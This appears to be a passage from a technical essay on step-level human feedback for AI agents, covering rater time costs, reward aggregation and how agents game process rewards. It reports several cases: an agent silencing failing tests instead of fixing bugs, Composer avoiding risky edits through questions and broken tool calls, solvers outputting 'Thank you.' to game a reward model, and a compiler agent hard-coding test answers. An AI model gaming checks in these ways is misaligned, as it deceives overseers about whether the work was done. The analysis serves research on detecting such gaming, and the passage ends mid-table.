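Under the first-error rule, raters label a run only up to its first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues adopted it partly to make their comparison of process and outcome supervision fair. For a correct solution, step labels and a whole-solution label give the same information, that every step is right. When a solution is wrong, step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision an even larger information advantage.

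They also argue that when no program can check the answer, the rule keeps the human effort similar for the two kinds of label, since judging a solution then means finding its first mistake. Someone giving a verdict on the whole solution can stop reading at that mistake, and someone labelling steps reads just as far, then spends a few seconds recording where it is.

The argument works less well for agents, because an agent can make a mistake, notice it and still finish the task properly. A rater who has to judge the whole run therefore can't stop at the first error. But if the end state is enough to judge the run, the rater may not need to read the steps at all. For example, the rater could check the shop's records to see whether the customer has the right refund.

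### A budget for one run

Suppose an agent's run has 50 steps, and a rater needs 30 seconds to read each step, 5 seconds to label it, and 3 minutes to check the end state.

| What the rater does | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the end state | | 3 minutes |
| Labels steps up to a first error at step 12 | 12 × 35 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Reads the whole run and gives one verdict | 50 × 30 seconds | 25 minutes |
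| Labels all the steps | 50 × 35 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Reads two whole runs and chooses the better one | 100 × 30 seconds | 50 minutes |

Fifty step labels add about 4 minutes to the 25 that a conscientious rater spends reading the run anyway. The large time savings come from reading less, either by stopping at an error or by looking only at the result. Comparisons take the most time if the rater reads both runs.

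Raters can spend less time per comparison by using each run in several comparisons. Someone who reads three runs in 75 minutes can compare all three pairs, which averages 25 minutes per comparison. But a ranking of three runs has only six possible orders, so the three comparisons together provide at most $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, while three unrelated comparisons could provide 3.

The first-error rule saves no time when no single step is wrong. If an agent takes 50 steps of the kind it took on the billing program, and each has an acceptable reason, the rater reads to the end, which takes the full 29 minutes. The rater then gives 50 favourable labels, the same labels an honest and flawless run would get in the same time.

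The rule also saves less time as the agent improves. If the first error, when there is one, always comes at step 12, the average run takes about 11 minutes to label when 20% of runs have no errors, 18 minutes when 50% have none, and 27 minutes when 90% have none.

Label types can be compared by how much information they provide per minute of rating. Suppose that half the runs fail, the first error in a failed run is equally likely to be at any of the 50 steps, and raters make no mistakes. An end check then provides 1 bit in 3 minutes, or 0.33 bits per minute. Step labels under the first-error rule provide about 3.8 bits in an average of 22 minutes, or 0.17 bits per minute. A comparison of two fully read runs provides at most 0.02 bits per minute.

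By this measure, a quick look at the result is the best use of a rater's time if the check is sound. At the end, the billing program's developers check whether the test suite reports any failures, and the agent's run passes. To find the unrepaired bugs, a rater would have to send two payments at once or print a discounted invoice, which takes longer than reading a test report and requires knowing what to try.

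A reusable check takes little work per attempt when the agent attempts the same task many times. If a programmer spends two hours writing a check and the agent makes 1,000 attempts, the check takes about seven seconds of work per attempt. Ma and colleagues describe a similar saving in a dataset on silent failures, where an expert describes the expected course of a run once per prompt. The dataset has 637 prompts and 5,169 runs, so each description serves about eight runs. Sun and colleagues point out that hand-written checks cover only a handful of tasks and that many real tasks have no outcome that a program could check.

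### Labels drafted by models

*Failure as a Process* (2026) studies coding agents using 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps. Labeling these by hand alone would have been too expensive, since one person would need over 600 hours at 35 seconds per step. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people independently reviewed each complete run, checked the evidence and decided on every label. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label). But both started from the model's draft, which may have raised it, as may also have happened in *AgentProcessBench*.

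A draft saves writing time, but not reading time if reviewers still read the whole run. In the invented budget, writing the labels takes only 4 of the 29 minutes, so a perfect draft would save at most 4 minutes. The saving is larger when labels need a written explanation. The times in *Counsel* are consistent with a limited saving, since its annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes per run even though a model had already flagged the errors. Reviewers could save much more time by reading only the flagged steps, but then they would not catch anything the model had missed.

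*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that converts records of agent runs from six formats into a nested list of steps, so researchers do not have to build a new labelling tool for every study. A language model reads ten runs and proposes up to three questions to ask about each step, and the user can edit the questions. The model then answers them for a run in three to five seconds, at a fraction of a cent per call. The tool records whether each answer came from a person or the model, and the model's suggestions never overwrite a person's decision.

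The evidence for the quality of these drafts is limited. Two models that labelled the same six runs agreed on 20 of 22 answers (91%), but models can make the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much time the drafts save a person.

Developers can also use model judges without human review. Sun and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.8 could judge their full set of 1,019 runs for about $100. The 800 hours of human work would cost $16,000 at the $20 an hour that Ma and colleagues assume, or 160 times as much. However, the judges are less reliable than the people and often accept failed runs. For their training set of nearly 100,000 examples, Sun and colleagues kept only runs on which several strong judges nearly all agreed. At 47 minutes per run, people would have needed about 78,000 hours to label 100,000 runs.

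Ma and colleagues generate the tasks themselves, so they need neither people nor models to judge the steps. Their agents solve escape-room puzzles, and the program that builds each puzzle also records the right result of every action. This gave them step labels on 5,200 runs at practically no cost per run. The method works only for tasks whose correct steps a program can determine in advance, which excludes most of the work people want agents to do.

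### Books judged in parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tested how much human time developers can save by having raters judge parts of a long task. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words. A program split each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries until one summary covered the whole book. Raters wrote or compared summaries at every level, and they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given for it.

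A rater needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to write a summary. That is over 50 times as long as a single task on one part of the book, which works out to about 15 minutes per task. Tasks on the original passages were shorter, at about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Wu and colleagues collected about 100,000 summaries and comparisons, and they estimate that the same hours would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books.

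Each label takes less time when raters judge only a part, but that saving disappears if they judge every part. At 4 minutes each, 200 passages take more than 13 hours, about as long as reading the book and summarizing it. Wu and colleagues saved time by training on a sample of the parts. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as a model trained on all levels.

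People still had to read whole books to judge the summaries. Two raters read each of 40 new books, which at 13 hours per book comes to about 1,000 hours. The best model's summaries were significantly worse than human ones on average, though over 5% of them scored 6 out of 7. Scores for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any of the separate parts, because mistakes from every level accumulated in the final summary.

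Sampling agent steps saves less time if raters need the history. In the invented run of 50 steps, labelling one randomly chosen step takes 35 seconds without the history, but nearly 13 minutes on average if the rater first reads everything before it. Wu and colleagues kept the reading short by giving raters the model's summaries of the preceding passages. Developers could do the same with an agent's earlier steps, but raters would then depend on what the summaries included.

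Missing context can change the meaning of a passage. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the model's summary reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance.

Wu and colleagues also describe a problem that more context for each part may not solve. A novel can develop a main theme, such as love or resentment, through details in many chapters that are each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. Similarly, a summary of the agent's earlier work on the billing program might reasonably leave out a loosened tolerance or a test that now runs at night.

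## When approved steps add up to the wrong thing

Developers have to combine step labels into a reward, and an agent can exploit the method they use even when every label is correct.

Suppose an agent files return forms for a shop. Raters give +1 to a step that makes progress and 0 to a step that undoes progress, and finishing the job earns 5. The agent puts a form in the right folder and takes it out again, and does this ten times. It earns 10, twice the bonus for finishing, and no forms are filed. Each +1 was a fair label, because filing the form improved on the situation just before, so the fault is in adding the labels up.

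### Positive circuits

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known case of this problem, in which an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. As researchers usually retell it, the agent was at first rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalized for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

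Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), call such loops positive circuits and argue that ordinary human feedback tends to create them. They looked at 46 people who had used reward and punishment to teach agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

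When trainers give mostly positive feedback, some loop of steps is likely to have a positive total reward. If $\gamma$, the weight on later rewards, is 1, an agent that can repeat the loop forever expects unlimited reward, which no finite bonus for finishing can match. Lowering $\gamma$ slightly doesn't help much. At 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is still worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

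In their first experiment, Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to each of 19 trainers' feedback on the car task, in which the car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They then trained new agents on the models with different values of $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, the agents failed to reach the top within the 400-step limit with all 19 models, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ they failed with 18. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$, and the five agents that Knox and Stone watched were all going round in loops.

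The trainers in that experiment had taught an agent that learned only from immediate reward, so their feedback may have suited a low $\gamma$. To test this, Knox and Stone had 42 people teach an agent to cross a small grid, using the same $\gamma$ for teaching and for the later test. Success fell steadily as $\gamma$ rose, although the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not statistically significant. Some trainers tried to adapt, and one whose agent learned with $\gamma$ at 0.9 reported that it hardly responded to reward and that only punishment worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total, including half of those from people who had mostly punished.

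Their remedy is to set $\gamma$ to 0, which removes the incentive to loop. A longer study, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), describes the drawback that the trainer has to micromanage, because the feedback can convey what to do in each situation but not what the goal is. An agent that takes later rewards into account could find a better route than its trainer knows, or a detour when the usual route is blocked.

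The longer study also tested a way to keep a high $\gamma$. When the agent reached the goal, it went straight back to the start, and the reward it earned there counted towards its earlier steps, so finishing no longer cut off its reward. With this change, agents with $\gamma$ at 0.99 learned the grid task successfully. But these agents could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per move. When the agent mainly updated squares near its current position, as many reinforcement learning methods do, performance fell, and the trainers' generosity again caused problems.

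Language-model agents face the same risk if developers add up their step labels. A run ends when the agent reports that it has finished. Most steps of a competent agent deserve approval, so an agent that finishes gives up the approval it would have received for further steps.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Developers can also prevent loops by choosing step rewards that cancel. Let $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, be a number attached to each situation $s$, such as the number of forms filed so far. For a step that leads from $s$ to $s'$, the reward is

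$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding rewards of this form to a task's existing reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted rewards over a run of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

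The potential of every situation between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer also sets the potential to 0 at the end of the run, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same whatever the agent does.

In the filing example with $\gamma$ at 1, putting a form in its folder earns 1 and taking it out loses 1. Ten rounds of doing both add up to 0, and the bonus of 5 for finishing is still worth pursuing. On the bicycle, riding away from the goal would lose as much reward as approaching it had earned.

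Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a worse behaviour earn the most reward unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced several well-known failures of earlier training schemes to extra rewards that did not have this form.

When humans score single steps, the total usually depends on the agent's route as well as where it starts and ends. Under the rules of Fan and colleagues, a mistake gets −1 and its repair gets +1, which cancel. But if the agent takes two steps that depend on the mistake before repairing it, those steps also get −1 each, and the agent returns to the situation where it started with a total of −2. Extra steps can also raise the total. An agent that finds an order in one call gets +1, while an agent that finds the customer, then the customer's list of orders, and then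 the order can get +3 for reaching the same point.

Raters could supply rewards of the right form if they judged situations instead of steps. After each step, a rater would estimate how close the work is to completion, and the developers would use the change from the previous estimate as the reward. The estimates can be inaccurate and still prevent loops, as long as the rater gives the same one whenever the agent returns to the same situation. The value that Sullivan and Koller derive for a shared opening could serve as an automatic estimate. If an opening has a value of 0.75, and the opening one step longer has a value of 1 because both attempts that share it succeed, that step gets a reward of 0.25.

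The theorem has a serious limitation for developers who want human feedback to prevent gaming, because extra rewards of this form preserve the best behaviour under the existing reward even if that behaviour is gaming. In the billing program, the existing reward depends on whether the test suite reports failures, so these extra rewards would leave the six test changes as good a strategy as before. They can help an agent learn faster, but developers who collect step labels because they distrust the outcome measure need labels that change which behaviour is best, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

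A simpler defence is to pay for each piece of progress only once. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, use this idea to train agents that answer questions about images with the help of cropping and search tools. Before the main training, a stronger model lists the $N$ pieces of evidence that each question requires. During training, a model judge checks whether each call aims at one of them and whether the agent extracts the information it needs. The reward is

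$$R = (1-\lambda_g)\,\frac{I}{N} + \lambda_g\,\frac{G - M}{N} - \lambda_d\,\frac{D}{N}$$

where $I$ is the number of listed items the agent has extracted, $G$ is the number it has looked for, $M$ counts calls that aim at nothing on the list, and $D$ counts repeated calls for the same item. The constants $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda_d$ set the weights. An agent that makes ten calls for the same item gets credit for one and a penalty for nine, and the reward can never exceed 1, however many calls it makes.

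Their 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 70.3% over seven test sets, compared with 68.3% for the strongest earlier agent of the same kind. That modest lead reflects the whole training method, not just the rule against repeats. The rule also depends on a complete list of calls, so an agent that finds a valid route the stronger model did not foresee receives a penalty for each unlisted call. An agent that sensibly rechecks a doubtful result may also receive a penalty.

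### Sums, products and minimums

Many developers avoid the problem by replacing the sum with another rule, usually the average, the product or the minimum. The table applies these rules to five invented runs, treating each step's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability that the step is good.

| Run | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sound steps at 0.98 | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
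| 50 sound steps at 0.98 | 49.0 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| 9 sound steps at 0.98 and a bad one at 0.30 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| The same run with 40 harmless steps added | 48.3 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| One polite message at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The sum rewards padding. The bad run with 40 extra steps scores almost five times as high as the short, sound run. The average limits the gain from padding, but harmless steps still dilute the effect of the bad step, so the padded run scores within 0.02 of a flawless run.

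Multiplying step scores gives longer runs lower scores, even when every step is sound. If each step scores 0.98, a sound run's score falls from 0.82 at 10 steps to 0.36 at 50, and a sound run of 70 steps would score below the ten-step run with the bad step. This matters little for mathematics solutions, which are short, and the product worked well when Lightman and colleagues used it to choose among them. But MiniMax M3 took a median of 218 steps on the tasks it solved in the October benchmark, and the product of 218 scores of 0.98 is about 0.01.

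Length and padding don't affect the minimum, but it depends only on the worst step. The run with one step at 0.30 gets the same score as a run with ten such steps, so once an agent has made a bad mistake, further mistakes of the same size don't lower the score. Even a sound run can contain a step that raters find hard to approve, such as a large payment. If that step scores 0.6, every other step can drop to 0.6 without changing the result.

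The polite message scores highest under every rule except the sum. The average, the product and the minimum depend only on the steps the agent took, so they can't penalise it for work it left out.

*AgentProcessBench* shows the difference between a sum and an average on real agent runs. Fan and colleagues used model judges to choose among eight attempts at each GAIA question. One method picked the attempt with the most approved steps, which is a kind of sum, and another picked the one with the largest share of approved steps, which is a kind of average. A third picked the first attempt that the judge considered successful. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method picked a correct attempt.

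| Judge | Judge's verdict on the outcome | Most approved steps | Largest share of approved steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 41.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 37.7 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 56.6 | 50.9 | 54.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

The share did better than the count with all five judges, but if the test had 53 questions, each gap is only two to four questions. With the three stronger judges, a simple verdict on the outcome did slightly better than either.

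The count of good steps still indicated success to some extent because nobody had trained these agents to maximise it. According to the human labels, successful GAIA runs averaged about three good steps and failed runs about two. An agent trained on the count would be rewarded for adding steps, even to the point where the count no longer indicated success.

Model judges also make padding easier. Fan and colleagues found that both the best proprietary judge and the best open one labelled too many steps +1, and that when they misjudged a neutral step, they often called it positive. They say this is because the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses, or doesn't use, a document it found. If developers train on the sum of such a judge's labels, they reward the agent for many steps that a human rater would have labelled 0.

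### Training on summed step rewards

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested how the rule for combining step scores affects reinforcement learning. They trained a process reward model on the human step labels in PRM800K, then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 math problems, with eight attempts per problem in each round.

The ordinary method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. If a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, the sums are 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, so training reinforces the first two steps and discourages only the last. If solvers usually begin by describing their approach, and those descriptions score well, training reinforces describing the approach and discourages trying to carry it out.

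Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in a real nine-step solution. The first three steps discussed the problem and had positive sums of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the six steps that tried to solve it all had negative sums.

Their alternative credits each step with the lowest score from that step onwards, up to the worst step in the solution. Steps after the worst one get nothing. In the example with three steps, each step is credited with −0.5. They implement this by changing the scores before the usual addition:

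$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}} \, r_i$$

The fraction gives each score a weight, and lower scores get larger weights. With the constant $T$ at 0.1, the worst of the three steps in the example keeps nearly all of its score of −0.5, and the other two drop to nearly 0. The weighted scores therefore add up to almost exactly the minimum.

With the sum, training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 updates, and the best saved version averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for the same model trained only on checked answers. Training with step rewards also needed only about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of training on checked answers on a 500-problem test.

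The minimum delayed gaming but did not prevent it. At update 270, the score from the process reward model rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and something similar happened in every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone. The 49.3% comes from a version saved before the collapse, and developers without an answer key might not have known when to stop. Other reward models may lead to collapse at a different point. Gadetsky and colleagues' larger mathematics model collapsed within 50 updates, although its reward also depended mainly on the worst step.

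Cheng and colleagues describe three ways the solvers gamed the reward. When the researchers summed the step rewards, a solver learned to discuss a problem without solving it. Another problem arose when they measured each step against the average reward per step in the solver's other attempts. An attempt with more steps lost out even if its total was the same, so the solver learned to write everything as one enormous step, which left the process reward model with only one thing to score. A coding agent could do much the same by putting twenty commands into a single script.

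Training on the minimum step score eventually failed because solvers learned to game it by writing almost nothing. They answered problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the answer empty. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect that nothing follows. Using the minimum also contributes, because missing steps don't lower it.

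The most effective fix was to add a small amount of outcome feedback. When 800 of the 8,000 problems also came with a reward for the right answer, the solver did not collapse in this way, and the mathematics model averaged 53.3%. That is 5 points more than with checked answers alone, but 4.5 of those points came from one contest test, where it scored 82.5% instead of 60%. The other two Qwen models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points from the combination.

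Even combining step rewards with an answer check failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards. At update 361, the solver began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in right answers, so the answer check rewarded them. The process reward model did not penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it. Training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers gave no reward to solutions that a program flagged as repetitive, the solver learned to repeat itself in ways the program did not detect.

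### Standing still and stopping early

Approved steps can add up to very little even when nobody trains an agent on them. In the early phase of PRM800K, some solutions got stuck in reasonable but unproductive steps because raters kept approving the next step. A rater asked whether a step is appropriate and correct has no reason to reject repeated restatements of the problem. On a scale of +1, 0 and −1, these steps are rated 0, so they don't lower the sum. Taking the product or the minimum of the step scores hardly penalises them either if the reward model gives them a high probability of containing no mistake.

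Developers could discourage an agent from standing still by subtracting a small penalty from its reward for each step. This also makes loops less rewarding, but it gives the agent a reason to give up. Suppose that finishing a task adds 5 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.05, and attempting a hard task takes 40 steps. An agent that succeeds half the time has an expected reward of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, its expected reward is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it does better by stopping at once.

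Agents that stop early can score well on step labels. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models whose runs make up *AgentProcessBench*, completed the fewest tasks, but a relatively high share of its steps were right. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make many mistakes.

The error-propagation rule widens the gap between persistent agents and those that stop early. If an agent works for 20 steps and makes a mistake at step 12 that affects everything after it, 11 of its 20 steps count as right, or 55%. An agent that takes two sensible steps and then wrongly reports that the task is impossible gets two of three steps right, or 67%. Developers who train on the share of good steps would reward the second agent for giving up.

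## Gaming that no single step reveals

In the billing program, the labels themselves may be at fault, rather than how developers combine them, because a rater might approve all six steps even though the agent repaired nothing. Whether raters would miss this depends on the kind of gaming and how much of the run they see.

### What makes gaming multi-step

Farquhar and colleagues define single-step gaming as an undesired action that receives a high reward. Multi-step gaming requires at least two steps that earn the high reward only in combination.

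Whether a run meets this definition depends on how the developers measure success. Suppose the reward is 1 if no tests fail and 0 otherwise. Making only five of the six changes to the billing program then gets a reward of 0, and making all six gets 1, so the run is multi-step gaming. If the reward is instead the share of the six tests that no longer fail, each change adds a sixth by itself, and the same run becomes six cases of single-step gaming. The changes are equally hard to spot under both rewards.

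The size of a step matters too, since an agent that makes all six changes with one command has taken only one step. Farquhar and colleagues likewise count a program that hard-codes the expected test outputs one by one as single-step gaming, because the agent writes it in a single turn.

They expect multi-step gaming to be harder to detect because there are more possible sequences of steps than single steps, an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one, and reinforcement learning can find strategies that lead into situations no human understands. But multi-step gaming is defined in terms of rewards, so a multi-step scheme can still include a step that any rater would reject, such as blocking the camera that monitors the work. Gaming therefore also has to be classified by how much a rater must see to recognise it.

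| Where the gaming becomes visible | Example | What a rater would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| In one step | A program that calls the slow reference version it was supposed to improve on | The code written in that step |
| In one run read as a whole | Six changes to failing tests and no repair | The changes together |
| Only across many runs | An agent that asks questions to avoid difficult work | How often it asks, over thousands of conversations |

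### Patterns across many runs

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer on feedback from users. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor turns users' responses to the current version into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours.

Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the rate of editing fell steeply. The developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

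Jackson and colleagues publish a chart of the editing rate but no count of the questions, so their account doesn't establish how much of the fall the questions explain. They also don't publish the reward itself. An invented version shows how the incentive could work. Suppose that an edit the user accepts earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1, and a question earns 0. If the user accepts the edit with probability $p$, editing has an expected reward of

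$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. The agent then does better by asking on every difficult request, however many questions it has already asked. A rater who reads one of these conversations sees a careful question about a difficult request and has little reason to object.

This was single-step gaming under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, because each question avoided its own penalty and no two questions were needed together. Reading a whole run still would not have exposed it, so the number of steps that gaming takes does not determine how many runs a rater must see to notice it.

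Jackson and colleagues describe another case that step-level raters would have handled well. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then began making broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, which kept those tasks from counting against it. A rater would have marked a broken call as a mistake without suspecting any pattern, and Cursor fixed the problem the same way, by counting broken calls as negative examples.

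A harmless example of this problem comes from OpenAI's chatbot models, which increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, one goblin in an answer could be charming, and the habit became hard to miss only across generations of models. The company traced it partly to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded such metaphors highly.

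The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Training then spread the habit to other styles. This could happen without anyone misjudging a single answer, because it was reasonable for a person to like the joke.

### Patterns in long coding tasks

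Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured gaming on 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agent could see tests of each feature separately. A hidden set of tests combined the same features, and the specification already required the combinations to work. The gap between the two pass rates is the measure of gaming:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

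In one task, agents built a database that had to select, join, group and filter records. They often wrote a separate handler for each operation, and each handler passed its own tests. But the handlers did not share information, so a query that joined two tables and then grouped the result by a joined column failed. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones.

A rater who saw only the grouping handler would probably approve it, since it does what its tests require. The fault is in how it works with the joining handler, and a rater who had read both could ask how the joining handler gets information about columns that the grouping handler adds. These databases are therefore easier to recognise as failures from the whole run. They don't meet the strict definition of multi-step gaming, though, because the visible score is the share of tests passed and each handler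 earns its own part of it.

Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks also produced difficult interactions between features.

The gap also includes inability, since an agent may write separate handlers because it can't design a shared structure. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding combined features to the visible tests. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to. The gap rose by 25 points on a C compiler task and barely changed on several others.

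Deliberate exploits were rare, and the most extreme one was visible in the code. On the compiler task, an agent worked out the expected outputs of the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table, so its program looked up answers instead of compiling. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same search had produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The automatic search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, and nobody was reading the code.

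Long gaming attempts can also be obvious. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that run for hours, reports that several attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more. In one, an agent that had to rewrite a large program in Rust tried to attack the evaluation through the build script, a file that runs automatically during compilation. A rater could object to that step on its own. Of 20 audited tasks, 15 had at least one run with an attempt and 10 had at least one that the audit classified as an exploit, but no exploit earned any reward.

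The gaming attempts in the same audit used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same tasks. An agent that could get one past the checks would avoid most of the work, which is a reason to expect more attempts.

### The case against approving steps one at a time

The argument that step-level feedback misses gaming in the combination has three parts:

1. A rater judges each step by whether it is acceptable in itself.
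2. In some gamed runs, every step is acceptable in itself.
3. So in those runs every label is favourable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are weaker than they look.

The instructions determine what a rater judges. Fan and colleagues ask raters whether a step advances the task, so a change that silences a failing test without repairing the bug should not earn +1. If a rater gives all six changes 0, the run's labels sum to 0, while an honest repair of six bugs earns at least 6. The training signal would then favour the honest run even though the rater never noticed the gaming. The risk of rewarding gaming is greatest when raters believe the developers' goal is a passing test suite, because each change then seems to advance that goal.

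A rater can also keep a running tally. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), Pan, Shen and colleagues tested how much a tally adds when a program keeps it, using 2,183 runs by five models on websites. After every step, the program computed 31 simple features of the run so far, including repeated actions, loops and errors. A small statistical model then predicted whether the run had already gone wrong.

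The measure was the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen bad moment than to a randomly chosen good one, and guessing would score 0.5. Running counts scored between 0.68 and 0.85 across the ten combinations of model and benchmark. The agents' own stated confidence, averaged over the run so far, scored between 0.54 and 0.69. Pan and colleagues conclude that the counts capture symptoms that can't be seen in single steps.

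The study was about predicting ordinary failure, whereas gaming produces runs that look successful. The labels marking where each run went wrong came from a language model, and in a sample of 150 runs, 80% of its choices were within one step of the human ones. The study supports the idea that evidence accumulates over a run, but it doesn't show that human raters keep track of it.

To illustrate such a tally with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of runs on the billing program are gamed, 20% of an honest agent's steps change only tests, and every step of a gamed run changes only tests. If the steps are otherwise independent, each test-only step multiplies the odds of gaming by five.

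| Test-only changes in a row | Probability that the run is gamed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 99% |

No single change to the tests is strong evidence of gaming, but by the third change gaming is more likely than not. Rating the third change −1 is awkward because it punishes the agent for the two steps before it. An agent trained on such labels might learn to make a trivial edit to the program between changes to the tests. Pan and colleagues convert their counts of loops, repetition and errors into rates, so this padding would lower those rates too.

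### Would a better-informed rater object?

The second premise says that every step in some gamed runs is acceptable in itself. The billing program seems to be an example, but each change depends on something the rater doesn't know:

- A rater who read the payment code would see that the test is unreliable because two payments can overwrite each other.
- Rounding errors in decimal fractions are normally far smaller than a tenth of a cent, so a programmer who knows this would question the five-cent tolerance.
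- Comparing the old and new invoices would show that the discounts had disappeared.
- One request to the real exchange-rate service would show that the program reads its replies wrongly.
- The suite's settings say that it runs on Linux, so a test restricted to Windows never runs.
- The year-end test was failing before the agent moved it, and slowness doesn't explain a failure.

If the agent had to explain why each test failed before changing it, a rater could check the explanations and would reject all six changes. The steps in this run look acceptable to a rater who lacks that information.

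Some steps are wrong only in combination, so each looks acceptable however much the rater knows about it separately. Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to $50 without asking a manager, and a customer wants $200 back. The agent issues four $50 refunds. Each one is within the limit, the customer is real, and the goods are back in the warehouse, but together the refunds evade the limit. A rater with the history can catch this at the second refund, which completes the pattern. Composer's conversations had no such step, and the full history of one conversation would not have helped.

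The more steps a scheme needs, the more likely a rater is to reject at least one, even if the rater would usually approve each step. If raters reject each of the six changes with probability 10%, independently, they reject at least one in 47% of runs. At 20%, the figure is 74%. Because the scheme needs all six changes, a single rejection stops it if the rater has to approve each change before the agent makes it. In this respect, multi-step gaming is easier to stop than single-step gaming, which has to get past a rater only once.

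Raters' mistakes weaken that protection because they are rarely independent. A team that accepts "the test is slow" as a good reason once will accept it again. The protection is also weaker if the labels are used only for later training, because one rejection then does not undo the run. Five approvals and one rejection still total 4, and the test suite still shows no failures.

### Six changes and three raters

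The test suite in this example has 200 tests, and six fail at the start. The table gives three raters' reactions to the agent's six steps. The first rater sees each step alone with the agent's reason for it, the second also sees everything before that step, and the third sees only the final test report. The reactions are guesses about how a competent rater in a hurry would respond.

| Step | Rater without history | Rater with history | Rater with the final report |
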